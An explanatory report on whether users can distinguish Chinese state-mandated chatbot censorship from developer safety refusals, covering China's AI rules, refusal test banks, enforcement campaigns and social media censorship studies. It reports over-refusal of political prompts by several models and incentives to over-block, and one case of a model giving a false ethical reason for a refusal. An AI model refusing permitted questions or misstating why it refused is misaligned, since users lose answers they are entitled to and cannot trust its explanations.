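# State Censorship and Safety Refusals in AI Chatbots: Can Users Tell Them Apart?

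## What is the difference between a censored answer and a safety refusal?

An AI chatbot may decline a request because its developer judges that the answer could hurt someone, or because a government requires the developer to withhold the subject. Chatbots in China refuse for both reasons, and either kind of refusal can reach the user as a short apology.

A chatbot asked how to build a bomb will typically reply with something like "Sorry, I can't help with that", which *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026) gives as an example of a refusal that developers train into their models. When asked what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989, Doubao, a Chinese chatbot from TikTok's parent company ByteDance, replies "Sorry, I can't answer your question", and a pop-up suggests a change of subject. The Chinese army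 killed protesters in Beijing that year, and the authorities have suppressed discussion of it ever since. The safety refusal withholds instructions that could get people killed, while the censored answer withholds history found in encyclopedias printed outside China.

State-mandated censorship means "government-mandated content restrictions implemented by companies under regulatory compulsion" (Pan and Xu, 2026, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*). The Chinese state leaves most of the deleting and blocking to private firms, which answer to a regulator that can fine them or shut them down. In a safety refusal, by contrast, a model declines a request because its developer judges that answering could cause harm. Such refusals are part of the model's safeguards, which are the training, rules and filters meant to keep it from causing harm.

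The wider term "political filtering" means any withholding or slanting of political answers, whatever the cause. It is needed because an outsider can often see that a political answer is missing without knowing why.

### Where a refusal can arise

An answer can be lost at any of several stages in building a chatbot. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, lists the training text, later fine-tuning and filtering applied afterward as possible causes of its missing answers.

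A model can give censored answers without anyone at the AI company intending it, because censorship has already removed material from its training text. Pan and Xu point out that decades of deletion have left little about protests and other collective action in Chinese online text. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) uses the term "censorship bias" for what can result when a model learns from the text that survives state deletion, alteration and self-censorship. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which even Western models avoided subjects banned in China when the user wrote in Simplified Chinese, the script of the mainland, but not in Traditional Chinese, the script of Taiwan and Hong Kong.

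Post-training comes next and teaches the model how to respond and what to decline. Developers show it examples of good answers and then reward the responses they prefer, including refusals. The model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, store what it learns, so anyone who copies them also copies the learned refusals. This matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found political refusals in the downloadable version of DeepSeek's R1 model when it was run outside the company's website.

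A business that runs its own service on a model, called an operator, can add instructions, usually as text placed before the user's first message. A bank might instruct its assistant to discuss only accounts and cards. The assistant would then decline a question about an election just as it would decline one about a bomb.

Finally, a filter outside the model may check the question before the model receives it or the answer before the user sees it. Ablove and colleagues argue that Chinese companies need such filters because post-training is unreliable. A model trained to refuse a question may still answer it, and users have found many ways to get around such training, so it is poorly suited to complying with a strictly enforced law.

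### Same words, same technique or same authority?

The claim that users cannot tell censorship from safety refusals conflates three questions: whether the two use the same wording, whether they use the same technique, and whether the same authority is behind them.

Censored answers only sometimes use the wording of safety refusals. When Naseh and colleagues asked R1 to discuss the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, it apologised and used safety language, describing itself as an assistant "designed to provide helpful and harmless responses". But open refusals like this one were rare. The researchers collected about 10,000 English prompts that R1 censored and that three other models did not treat as harmful. R1 openly refused fewer than 3% of them and answered the rest with stock replies favourable to China. For example, when asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement,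 it replied that Taiwan has always been part of China. Promoting an approved account in this way is called steering. It differs from both open refusal and deflection, in which the reply avoids the request without openly refusing it.

Safety refusals have become less apologetic. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, gave 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and sorted the refusals by the reason given. About 70% appealed to ethics, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the model's own rules and 1% claimed inability. Models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, compared with 0 to 4% by early 2026, so a bare "sorry, I can't" is no longer typical of a safety refusal from those two companies. Li and colleagues tested only harmful requests, so their results don't show how the same models word political refusals. They also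 counted refusals that cite the law as appeals to ethics, so the percentages don't distinguish rules the developer chose from rules a state imposed.

The reason a chatbot gives for refusing may be wrong. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) includes a conversation in which a model declined to collect data from a website, saying this was unethical and against OpenAI's policies. In fact, it could not collect the data because it had no internet access. A model generates its explanation the same way it generates any other text, so the explanation is not guaranteed to be correct.

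Censorship and safety refusals overlap much more in technique. Post-training can teach a model to refuse requests for bomb recipes or questions about the history of 1989, and a filter can look for either. In the test by Li and colleagues, about 2% of requests ended in an error message from a safety filter. Ablove and colleagues found the same kind of filter enforcing political rules in Chinese services. Users often cannot see which technique stopped them. DeepSeek's website gave no warning when a filter blocked a question, and the researchers had to decrypt the traffic between browser and server to tell the block from a trained refusal. Noels and colleagues rely on a rougher clue, which is whether the wording varies. If the identical sentence comes back for many different questions, it probably came from a filter, whereas a refusal that varies in its wording probably came from the model.

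Where a restriction is built in affects how widely it applies, but doesn't show who wanted it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) observe in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* that a restriction in the software around a model affects only the company's own service, while one in the model's parameters is present in every copy.

State-mandated censorship and safety refusals differ in whose authority is behind them, which is what users are least able to observe. Researchers have to rely on outside evidence, such as what the law requires or whether a model that refuses a request about China accepts the same request about another country. Noels and colleagues concede that an audit like theirs often cannot establish intent, so they use the word "censorship" loosely.

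### Does censorship need a government?

Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, argue that whether a restriction counts as safety or censorship depends on the observer's values. They say that safety training and censorship both aim to stop a model from producing what its trainer does not want, and that people typically say "censorship" when they consider the restriction undesirable. This seems right as a description of how people talk, but it means that evidence cannot settle the question. Two people could agree on every fact about Doubao's refusal, including the law behind it, and still disagree about whether it was censorship. Pan and Xu's definition depends on whether the law compels the company, which a third person could in principle check.

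Other researchers draw the line by subject or by comparing models. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) define a refusal as any case where a model declines to answer, whatever the motive, and censorship as refusal that suppresses politically sensitive content. Naseh and colleagues call a restriction "global" censorship when R1 and its main competitors all refuse, as with instructions for making explosives, and "local" censorship when only R1 refuses. This is easy to test, but it depends only on how many models refuse. An unusually cautious developer with no government behind it would be classed as a local censor, and if every country passed the same political law, the resulting refusals would be classed as global.

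Some philosophers object to limiting the word "censorship" to states. Cohen and Cohen (2022), in *The Possibility and Defensibility of NonState 'Censorship'*, argue that private actors can censor, and that it is permissible for them to do so in many cases where it would not be for a state. Messina's *Private Censorship* starts from the fact that most complaints about censorship in the West this century concern employers, media companies and online platforms acting without state coercion. The Washington Examiner's review of the book, *Does it take a government to censor?*, illustrates Messina's definition with an editor who drops a commissioned editorial because subscribers would cancel.

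Child sexual abuse material is a difficult case for a legal definition of censorship. Governments ban it and companies must obey, so a model's refusal to produce it fits Pan and Xu's wording exactly. Yet hardly anyone would ordinarily call that refusal censorship, which Cyberey and Evans can explain by the fact that hardly anyone wants the restriction lifted. The legal definition still works if "state-mandated" describes only who gave the order, not whether the order was good. A refusal can also have two sources. Developers would surely refuse to produce this material even without the law, whereas developers outside China, who are under no order to suppress the events of 1989, let their models discuss them. Refusing the bomb request can also have both sources. China's rules for generative AI forbid threats to the socialist system and the promotion of terrorism and violence, so a Chinese chatbot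 that will not explain how to make a bomb may be applying both the law and a safety policy.

A company's own political caution causes the opposite problem, because it can lead to political refusals that no state requires. Yadav and colleagues tested seven models on 3,600 politically sensitive prompts. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from the American company Meta, completely refused 63% of them and OpenAI's GPT-4o refused 37%, compared with 26% for a Llama model that DeepSeek had retrained on R1's output. Some of the prompts ask for harmful things, so these figures mix safety with politics. Neither American company is subject to a law like China's, so under Pan and Xu's definition their refusals would not be censorship unless some other law required them. Under Messina's definition, a refusal meant to protect the company's sales might well be censorship. The term "political filtering" covers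 the politically motivated refusals without settling whether they are censorship.

The law can also lead companies to refuse requests that it does not explicitly prohibit them from answering. Liu and colleagues note that a company which risks punishment mainly for answering too much has a reason to refuse more than the rules demand. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong. It seems very unlikely that a regulator would ask for that. If the inscriptions were the cause, the company guessed clumsily at what the law requires, and it seems fairer to attribute the refusal to the law than to any judgement about harm.

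Sometimes a model fails to answer because it lacks the information. This complicates measurement because Pan and Xu count "I do not know" and "I do not have" as signs of refusal. One Chinese model they tested identified Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist, and they acknowledge that wrong answers can come from blocking or from limited training data. If the data is limited because the state deleted material, the state is still an indirect cause. But the AI company carried out no order, so the legal definition does not cover the case. The observer's values don't help much either, because the company imposed no restriction for an observer to approve or disapprove of.

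The table sorts refusals by what stands behind them; a single refusal can belong in more than one row.

| Source | Who decides | Where it usually arises | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| State law | A government, through a company that must comply | Post-training or a service filter | Doubao declines to say what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989 |
| Developer policy | The company that made the model | Post-training or a service filter | A model declines to explain how to build a bomb |
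| Operator policy | The business running a service on the model | The operator's instructions or a service filter | A bank's assistant declines to discuss an election |
| Missing knowledge | Nobody directly, though state deletion may have thinned the text | Training text | A model says it does not know who a dissident is |

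## What does Chinese law require AI services to refuse?

China's published rules prohibit AI services from generating broad kinds of content, such as calls to overthrow the socialist system, but do not list forbidden questions. A technical standard turns these prohibitions into a test with two sets of questions, one that a model must refuse and one that it must answer.

### The Interim Measures

The main rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, issued them with six other central government bodies. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company or university that uses a model only internally is exempt.

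Article 4 requires providers to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", the Communist Party's official list of national virtues. They must keep out content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security, harms the nation's image, advocates terrorism, or promotes ethnic hatred, violence or obscenity, along with "fake and harmful information". They must also prevent discrimination, respect intellectual property and protect other people's health, reputation and privacy.

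Article 9 makes the provider responsible as the producer of the content, so a company cannot defend itself by saying the model generated it. Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, retrain the model and report the matter to the authorities. The provider must also warn or cut off users who use the service for illegal activities, and report them.

For penalties, Article 21 refers to other laws, including the Cybersecurity Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. Where those laws set no penalty, regulators can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order it to fix the problem. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, they can order it to suspend the service. Criminal conduct can also be prosecuted.

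Article 17 also requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file details with the regulator. The phrase roughly means services that could shape what people think or help them organise, which easily includes general-purpose chatbots. In *Cybersecurity 2026*, Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the firm Fangda Partners, describe a "dual filing" in practice, in which the provider files its algorithm with the central regulator and its generative AI service with the provincial one.

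Providers had filed 302 services by the end of 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*. The total had reached 1,245 by 31 October 2026, according to *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), the latest notice from the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Another 955 apps and functions that run on an already filed model had completed a simpler local registration.

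### How the standard tests a model

In February 2024 a national standards committee, TC260, published a technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), to support the filing process. The committee told providers to assess their own services, or hire someone to do it, and to submit the assessment report when filing. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a full national standard numbered GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. Its drafters included a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and companies it applies to, among them Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek.

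Both documents list the same five groups of risks, 31 in all.

| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Required in the must-refuse bank? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of socialist core values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, terrorism, pornography | Yes |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | Yes |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, disclosure of trade secrets | No |
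| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, invasion of privacy | No |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Seriously wrong or useless medical information | No |

The provider writes at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, then samples at least 1,000 of them and checks the model's answers. At least 90% of the answers must contain none of the risks.

A separate test measures refusals. The provider builds two banks of at least 500 questions each, one that the model should refuse and one that it should not. The first has at least 20 questions for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups. The second must cover China's political system, beliefs, national image, culture, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health. Testers draw at least 300 questions from each bank. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first sample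 and no more than 5% of the second.

Suppose a company samples 300 questions that its model should refuse and 300 that it should answer. To pass, the model must refuse at least 285 of the first group and can refuse no more than 15 of the second. It refuses 288 and 12, so it passes. The company then trains the model to be more cautious, and in the next test it refuses 297 and 24. The model now refuses more of the questions it should refuse, but it fails because it also refuses 8% of those it should answer.

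The pass marks apply to each bank as a whole, so a model can do very badly on one subject and still pass. If 20 of the 500 questions in the second bank concern Chinese history, a random sample of 300 will contain about 12 of them. A model that refused all 12 and answered everything else would have a refusal rate of 4%, which is within the limit. The provider also chooses the questions, and the standard does not prevent it from including history questions about the Tang dynasty and leaving out the 1989 Tiananmen protests.

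The second bank gives companies a reason to make their models answer with the official account. That is the safest response, because a model risks failing if it refuses every question about China's political system or answers them with prohibited content. The TC260 document also instructed providers to check what users enter so as to guide the model towards "positive" content. Naseh and colleagues found stock pro-China replies in DeepSeek's R1, which is consistent with these rules, although R1 came out before the 2025 standard and its developers may have had other reasons.

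The tests also help explain why censorship turns up in downloaded models. The 2025 standard defines model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any other processing. On a plain reading, a company must train the restrictions into the model itself to pass, because filtering out prohibited answers afterward would not help. Restrictions trained into the model remain in downloaded copies.

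The standard regulates the training text as well. A provider may not use a source in which more than 5% of the sampled content is "illegal and unhealthy", a term that covers 29 of the 31 risks. The 2024 document also banned training on information that the state already blocks online. Some gaps in a Chinese model's knowledge may therefore come from the AI company's filtering under these rules, as well as from the earlier deletions that Pan and Xu describe.

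It is less clear how binding these requirements are. The 2024 version put the question banks and refusal marks in the main text, but the 2025 version moved them to an appendix marked "for Reference". Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published the English translation of the 2025 standard, doubts that the standard's stricter measures are enforceable given the intense competition among Chinese companies and how quickly they release models.

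### One word for safety and security

The titles of both documents use the Chinese word *anquan* (安全), which means both "safety" and "security". The 2025 standard's own English title is "Basic security requirements", but the Georgetown translators chose "safety" because most of the text concerns accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate attacks. The same assessment is therefore called a "security assessment" in English versions of the Interim Measures and a "safety assessment" in the Georgetown translation of the standard.

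The double meaning matters because the law mostly doesn't treat political content separately. The same list, assessment and filing cover subversion, racism and leaked personal data. Even the group headed "socialist core values" includes promoting terrorism and pornography alongside inciting subversion. Under the TC260 document, providers were to take measures such as suspending users who entered illegal or unhealthy information three times in a row or five times in a day, with no exception for political content. The 2025 version keeps the rule but lets providers set the number.

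Chinese law applies the same procedure to censorship and safety and describes them in largely the same vocabulary. They are still distinct subjects, since the list has separate entries for subversion and terrorism and providers must have a method for identifying each of the 31 risks. Under Pan and Xu's definition, which depends on legal compulsion, a Chinese chatbot's refusal to produce racist abuse is as much state-mandated as its refusal to discuss 1989. Because both refusals have the same legal source, separating censorship from safety requires looking at what each rule protects.

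The list barely covers some of the dangers most familiar from safety work outside China. A passage in the TC260 document instructed providers to watch for AI that could write malware, help create biological or chemical weapons, deceive humans or copy itself. None of these was among the 31 risks, so the question banks did not have to cover them, and the 2025 standard dropped the passage. Neither document mentions bomb-making instructions, although the ban on promoting terrorism may cover them.

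### Enforcement

The regulator enforces the rules partly through campaigns called "Clear and Bright" (*Qinglang*). On 30 April 2025 it launched a three-month, two-phase campaign against the abuse of AI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China deployed special campaign "Clear and Bright"*. The first targets included AI products that had skipped filing or registration and apps that digitally undress people, according to the National Law Review. By 20 June the authorities had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, removed 960,000 items of content and shut down 3,700 accounts, according to The Star's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025). In Shanghai alone they took down about 2,700 AI agents, according to TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025).

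A second, four-month campaign began in April 2026 and also covered models' registration and safety review, according to The Star's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). Weak filtering was now an explicit target. According to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), the state news agency's account of the first phase, the regulator focused on unfiled models, AI platforms with inadequate review and filtering, poisoned training data and missing labels on AI-generated content. It dealt with more than 14,000 products and removed over 6 million items. Alibaba improved its keyword blocking, and the AI company Zhipu built a system to catch users who change the apparent purpose of a conversation partway through. MiniMax blocked attempts to write viruses and phishing software, which any developer would call a safety measure. For what appears to be the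 second phase, an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026) reports that 5.6 million posts and 2,400 apps were removed or penalised.

These totals show that regulators act on a large scale, but not how many cases, if any, involved a chatbot that was too frank about politics. The announced targets are mostly fraud, impersonation, sexual content, rumours and harm to children. The advocacy group Human Rights in China argues in its *HRIC Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) that political requirements are increasingly part of how AI systems are designed and run.

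China is still adding rules for AI services. Interim measures on human-like AI interaction services took effect in July 2026, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly AI bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree. The same issue reports that China's economic planning agency wants to speed up work on a general AI law. Human-like services already go through filing, and the Cyberspace Administration of China counted one among the 133 new filings in September and October.

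### Why companies block too much

Liu and colleagues argue that a company punished mainly for answering too much will refuse too much. To illustrate, suppose a prohibited answer harms a company 99 times as much as a needless refusal, since the answer may lead to a suspension and the refusal only irritates a user. If the chance that an answer is prohibited is *p*, allowing it has an expected harm of 99*p*, and blocking it has an expected harm of 1 − *p*. Blocking does less expected harm whenever *p* is above 1%, so the company would block a question even if it were 98% sure that the answer was legal.

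The ratio is invented, but the same reasoning applies to any large imbalance. Vague rules make over-blocking more likely, because few companies could be 99% sure what "harming the nation's image" excludes. A developer outside China that fears a scandal over a dangerous answer faces the same calculation, so over-blocking is not unique to censorship. In China, however, the state both writes the vague rule and sets the penalty.

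The 5% limit on wrongful refusals discourages companies from blocking too much, and censorship regimes rarely limit refusals at all. The 2025 standard even requires models to answer every question that is not obviously extreme or an obvious attempt to obtain illegal content. But the limit is weak, because companies write the test questions themselves. The test also counts only the model's refusals, so a filter outside the model could probably block far more than 5% of questions without affecting the score. Specialised models can also exclude some topics from the questions they must answer. A medical chatbot can leave out Chinese history, for example, but history must then be added to the questions it must refuse.

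Judging from the rules, companies have a motive to over-block, and the 2026 campaign against weak filtering strengthens it. How many of any chatbot's refusals result from that motive would have to be measured.

### Must a company explain a refusal?

Neither the Interim Measures nor the standard requires a provider to tell a user why it refused a question. Article 15 of the Interim Measures does require providers to offer an easy way to complain, publish how long a response will take and report the outcome. The standard requires them to disclose the service's limitations on the homepage or in the user agreement, and to announce that repeated illegal input can lead to suspension. A company could meet all these requirements without mentioning that it refuses questions on political subjects.

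Neither document forbids an explanation either, so under these texts a chatbot could tell a user that Article 4 prevented it from answering. Other laws or private instructions from officials might still discourage this, and a company may not want to draw attention to what it censors. The Cyberspace Administration of China does require apps already on the market to display the name and filing number of the model they use.

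## What did research on Chinese social media show about how censorship works?

Chinese internet companies were enforcing vague content rules long before they had chatbots. Researchers copied social media posts before censors reached them, then compared the deleted posts with those that survived. The best-known of these studies found that censors tolerated much criticism of the government but deleted posts about protests and other events that might bring people together. Later work, much of it on the chat app WeChat, has narrowed that finding.

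### Which posts disappeared

For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) built a system that downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites during the first half of 2011 and repeatedly checked whether each post was still online. They chose 85 topics, from jailed dissidents to an online video game, collected about 3.7 million posts, and analysed a random sample of 127,000. With other periods and topics included, they examined 11.4 million posts. Censors removed about 13% on average, mostly within a day.

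The study compared two explanations of censorship. The first is that China's leaders want to suppress criticism of the state, its policies and themselves. The second is that they want to suppress anything with collective-action potential, meaning that it could help people organise. King and colleagues judged this potential by the event a post discussed, regardless of the post's wording. An event counted if it involved offline protests or crowds, concerned people who had organised such action before, or stirred up the kind of nationalism that had led to protests in the past. If the second explanation is right, censors should delete posts about such events whether they praise or criticise the government.

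How sensitive a topic seemed in advance did little to predict how many posts censors would delete. They removed 24% of posts on the topics that the researchers had rated most sensitive, and 16 to 17% on the others. Deletion rates varied more with the kind of event behind a sudden burst of discussion. The researchers found 87 bursts and traced each to a real event. When the event had collective-action potential, the share of posts deleted was on average 27 percentage points higher than at other times on the same topic. The share was slightly lower than usual when the event was a government policy or other news.

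The researchers then separated posts that criticised the state from posts that supported it. Censors deleted about 80% of each kind in posts about three events with collective-action potential: the arrest of the artist and dissident Ai Weiwei, protests in Inner Mongolia, and bombings in the city of Fuzhou over the demolition of homes. They deleted about 10% of each kind in posts about three other subjects, the one-child policy, corruption policy and rising food prices.

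One blogger described a named city's government as "shameless with greed", and the post stayed up. Censors removed a post that condemned the Fuzhou bomber and praised the state's efforts to compensate people for demolished homes. They also cracked down on a false rumour that iodised salt protects against radiation. The rumour, which had nothing to do with the state, had set off panic buying after the Fukushima nuclear accident.

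Pornography and criticism of the censors did not fit this pattern, because censors deleted both at a high rate whether or not there was a burst of discussion. The same people therefore removed both sexual content, which many platforms elsewhere also ban, and complaints that only a censor would want to hide. China's AI rules now similarly put pornography and subversion on one list.

King, Pan and Roberts (2014) argue in *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China* that an authoritarian government has reason to tolerate insults because national leaders can use open criticism to identify corrupt or incompetent local officials and replace them before the anger spreads. Protest is more dangerous to the government because each person who joins makes others more likely to join. Liu and colleagues explain that joining a protest is risky if few others come and safer if many do, so people watch for signs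 of what others will do. Readers learn that a protest is happening even from a post condemning it.

### An experiment and a home-made website

The 2013 study could only follow posts that had appeared online, but many Chinese sites hold some posts back until a censor has read them. For their 2014 study, King and colleagues therefore submitted their own posts and watched what happened to each.

The researchers opened two accounts on each of 100 sites, including the country's three biggest Twitter-like services, and submitted 1,200 posts in three rounds between April and July 2013. Native speakers wrote every post by hand, some for the government and some against it, using the same keywords for both. The researchers then assigned the posts to accounts at random, so if censors treated one kind of post more harshly, the author's style or the account's history was unlikely to be the cause.

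Four of the events had collective-action potential: the funeral of a Tibetan woman who had set herself on fire in protest, a village dispute over land taken for a golf course, Ai Weiwei's release of an album about his imprisonment, and a deadly clash between police and members of the Uyghur minority in Xinjiang. Writing about one of these events instead of an ordinary policy or scandal raised the chance of censorship by about 20 to 40 percentage points. Whether a post supported or opposed the government made no measurable difference.

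The team also looked for limits to the rule and found that censors deleted posts about an online-only protest, or about marches in Hong Kong, no more often than posts about ordinary news. Separately, the researchers collected 82,280 posts about President Xi Jinping's visit to a Beijing bun shop, which people used to discuss corruption, house prices and the absence of elections. Censors deleted 18% of the posts critical of Xi and 14% of the supportive ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

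To learn how companies carry out censorship, King and colleagues also set up a social media site inside China that only they could use. They bought a web address, rented server space and installed popular Chinese forum software. The software's support staff explained how to keep the site within the government's requirements and recommended two or three censors for every 50,000 users. The researchers used that ratio to estimate that internet companies employed between 50,000 and 75,000 censors. The software could hold back posts by keyword, author, internet address or time of day, and each site chose its own settings.

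In the experiment, 66 of the 100 sites automatically held at least some posts for review. They held 40% of everything the team submitted, and 63% of the held posts, about a quarter of all submissions, never appeared. King compared this stage to purgatory, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media* (2013). The filters held slightly more posts that supported the government than posts that opposed it, apparently because someone praising an anti-corruption policy uses the word "corruption" a lot. Distinguishing posts about protests from posts about policy was mostly left to human censors.

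Government-run sites held back the most posts and private sites the fewest. Based on interviews and similar evidence, the researchers think this is because a government employee who lets a dangerous post through can be fired immediately, while a private company wants lively discussion to attract users. This supports the argument that Chinese AI companies over-block because they are punished more for allowing too much than for blocking too much. It also suggests that competition for users encourages them to block less.

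### Did censors really tolerate criticism?

Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, point out that many of the posts in the 2013 study coincided with official consultations, in which the state asks the public to criticise its proposals. The 2013 study counted this solicited criticism together with unsolicited criticism, which a government may delete even if it leaves up the criticism it asked for. After reanalysing the data and reading censorship directives, they concluded that the evidence supports only "a more conservative version" of the original claim.

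The 2014 study had already partly answered this. Two of its subjects, Xi's lunch and a rape case involving the son of a well-known army singer, were not policy proposals open for comment, and censors treated critical and supportive posts on them roughly equally. But these few cases cannot show how censors treat unrequested criticism in general.

The kind of criticism may also matter. For *The Dilemma of Criticism*, Shao (2018) asked about 60 Chinese media professionals to rate the political sensitivity of invented news stories. They rated stories that challenged the Communist Party's right to rule as more sensitive, while complaints about poor public services made little difference on their own. Shao also objects that three of the four protest events in the 2014 experiment challenged one-party rule, so the censors may have been reacting partly to that. In the fourth, the land dispute, villagers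 opposed only low-ranking officials, yet posts about it were still more likely to disappear. The finding that collective action makes censorship more likely therefore still holds, but it is less certain that censors are indifferent to criticism. The ratings are limited because they record what journalists expect censors to do rather than what censors actually do.

The evidence from WeChat is harder to reconcile with the original finding. Ng (2015), in *Politics, Rumors, and Ambiguity*, followed more than 36,000 posts on WeChat's public accounts, a blogging feature, between June 2014 and March 2015. Many of the deleted posts were about government policy, news and especially corruption, topics that King and colleagues had found censors mostly left alone. Ng's sample was not random, and he acknowledges that WeChat may be unusual or that official priorities may have changed. Ji and Bowersox (2022),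 in *Censorship in the Semi-private Domain*, ran an experiment on WeChat and found that censors treated criticism and calls for collective action with "equal hostility". Tai and Fu (2020), in *Specificity, Conflict, and Focal Point*, held that existing theories do not yet fully explain Chinese censorship, and compared 2,280 censored WeChat articles with similar ones that survived.

WeChat has also blocked material that seems neither critical nor useful for organising. *Managing the Message* (2025), by Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that studies internet controls, reports that around the Communist Party's 19th congress in 2017, WeChat blocked even references to the party's own policies and ideology. This probably blocked some messages that supported the government. Citizen Lab could not tell whether the company was over-blocking to avoid a reprimand or following a government strategy.

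The finding that Chinese censors target collective action, such as protests, has held up better than the finding that they leave critics alone. Evidence from several methods supports the first, while the evidence for the second comes mainly from blogs, forums and microblogs between 2011 and 2013.

### Fear, friction and flooding

Deleting a post is only one way to control what people read. Margaret Roberts, who co-wrote the 2013 and 2014 studies, distinguished three mechanisms of censorship in a 2018 book. Fear of punishment keeps people from speaking or reading. Friction makes information slower or harder to get, and flooding buries it under other material.

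A 2013 crackdown on the microblogging service Weibo illustrates censorship through fear. Ng recounts that the authorities detained a finance blogger with 12 million followers and were suspected of detaining hundreds of other users. An analytics firm reported that prominent users posted 20% less in August than in January. Fear may not explain the whole drop, since some users were bored with Weibo and moving to WeChat anyway.

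The automatic review in the 2014 experiment created friction. Even if a site eventually published a held post, it usually did so a day or two later, when the conversation might have moved on. Keyword filters also create friction. Some Chinese users got past them by writing the Chinese word for "river crab", which sounds like the word for "harmony", but readers had to know the trick to find the posts. Liu and colleagues, summarising Roberts, note that such obstacles deter many people even when determined users can get around them.

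The evidence for flooding comes from government-paid commenters. In 2013, King and colleagues cited an estimate of 250,000 to 300,000 such commenters, known as the "50 cent party". King (2024), in *Reverse Engineering Chinese Government Information Controls*, presented joint work with Pan and Roberts which concluded that the government fabricates posts for "strategic distraction, not engaged argument", meaning that the commenters mostly try to change the subject and seldom answer critics.

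Unlike fear, friction and flooding can work to a government's advantage without people noticing them. Someone who gives up on a slow page or reads a cheerful post instead may not know that a censor was involved. How people react when they do notice bears on whether they accept a restriction as legitimate.

### What WeChat told its users

WeChat used to tell users when it blocked a message. In tests that Citizen Lab ran before 2016, a user who tried to send a forbidden word received the reply "Your message could not be sent due to local laws, regulations, and policies." By June 2016, the notice was gone. Citizen Lab's *One App, Two Systems* (2016) reports that blocked messages then failed to arrive without any notice to the sender or the receiver. They could find out only by comparing their chat logs.

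WeChat checks messages on its own servers, so the researchers could not extract a list of banned words from the app. Instead, they sent batches of keywords through WeChat, testing 26,821 that other Chinese apps had blocked. In one-to-one chats, the only blocked term they found was the name of Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, written in two forms of Chinese script. Two months later, WeChat no longer blocked it.

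Group chats, which could hold up to 500 people, had many more blocked terms. The filter there often blocked combinations of terms. A message containing "June 4", "student" and "democracy movement" disappeared, although each term alone went through. June 4 is the date of the 1989 killings in Beijing, but the rule also blocked a harmless test sentence about a student with a birthday on that day who was reading a book about democracy movements. Citizen Lab suggests that WeChat may filter groups more heavily because a message there reaches more people. This fits the idea that censors worry most about people organising, even though many of the blocked words did not call for action.

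The filter applied only to accounts registered with a mainland Chinese phone number, and it kept applying when their users went abroad. In a group with members in several countries, a Chinese user's message could therefore disappear, while a Canadian user faced no keyword filter.

Other services and other parts of WeChat did give notices. *A Systematic Analysis of Social Media Censorship in China* (Fu, 2021) shows one from a removed WeChat article. The table compares what users saw.

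| Where | What the user saw | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Blogs and forums, 2011 | An apology that the page was missing, deleted or under investigation, sometimes with cartoon police officers | None, though the cartoons pointed to the internet police |
| WeChat chats, before 2016 | A notice that the message could not be sent | Local laws, regulations and policies |
| WeChat chats, from June 2016 | Nothing | None |
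| WeChat public accounts, 2014–15 | A notice that "multiple people" had reported the content | Complaints from other users |
| WeChat article in Fu's slides | A notice that the content broke the rules, with a link to them | A user's complaint, WeChat's own check, and the law |

The old chat notice was the most accurate of these about where the restriction came from, although it did not name a law or an official. The notices on public accounts are more doubtful. Ng read hundreds of censored posts and questioned how many of them other users had reported. He also found signs that WeChat screened some posts automatically before anyone could read them. If he is right, WeChat told readers that the public had objected to posts the company itself had removed, so the notices were visible but misled people about who made the decision.

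### What changes when a chatbot is the intermediary

Ablove and colleagues found that five Chinese chatbots still relied on older blocking methods like those WeChat and a Chinese version of Skype had used. A chat app only has to check the messages people send each other, but a chatbot company has to check the chatbot's answers as well as users' questions, because a chatbot can give a prohibited answer to a harmless question, sometimes by making up facts.

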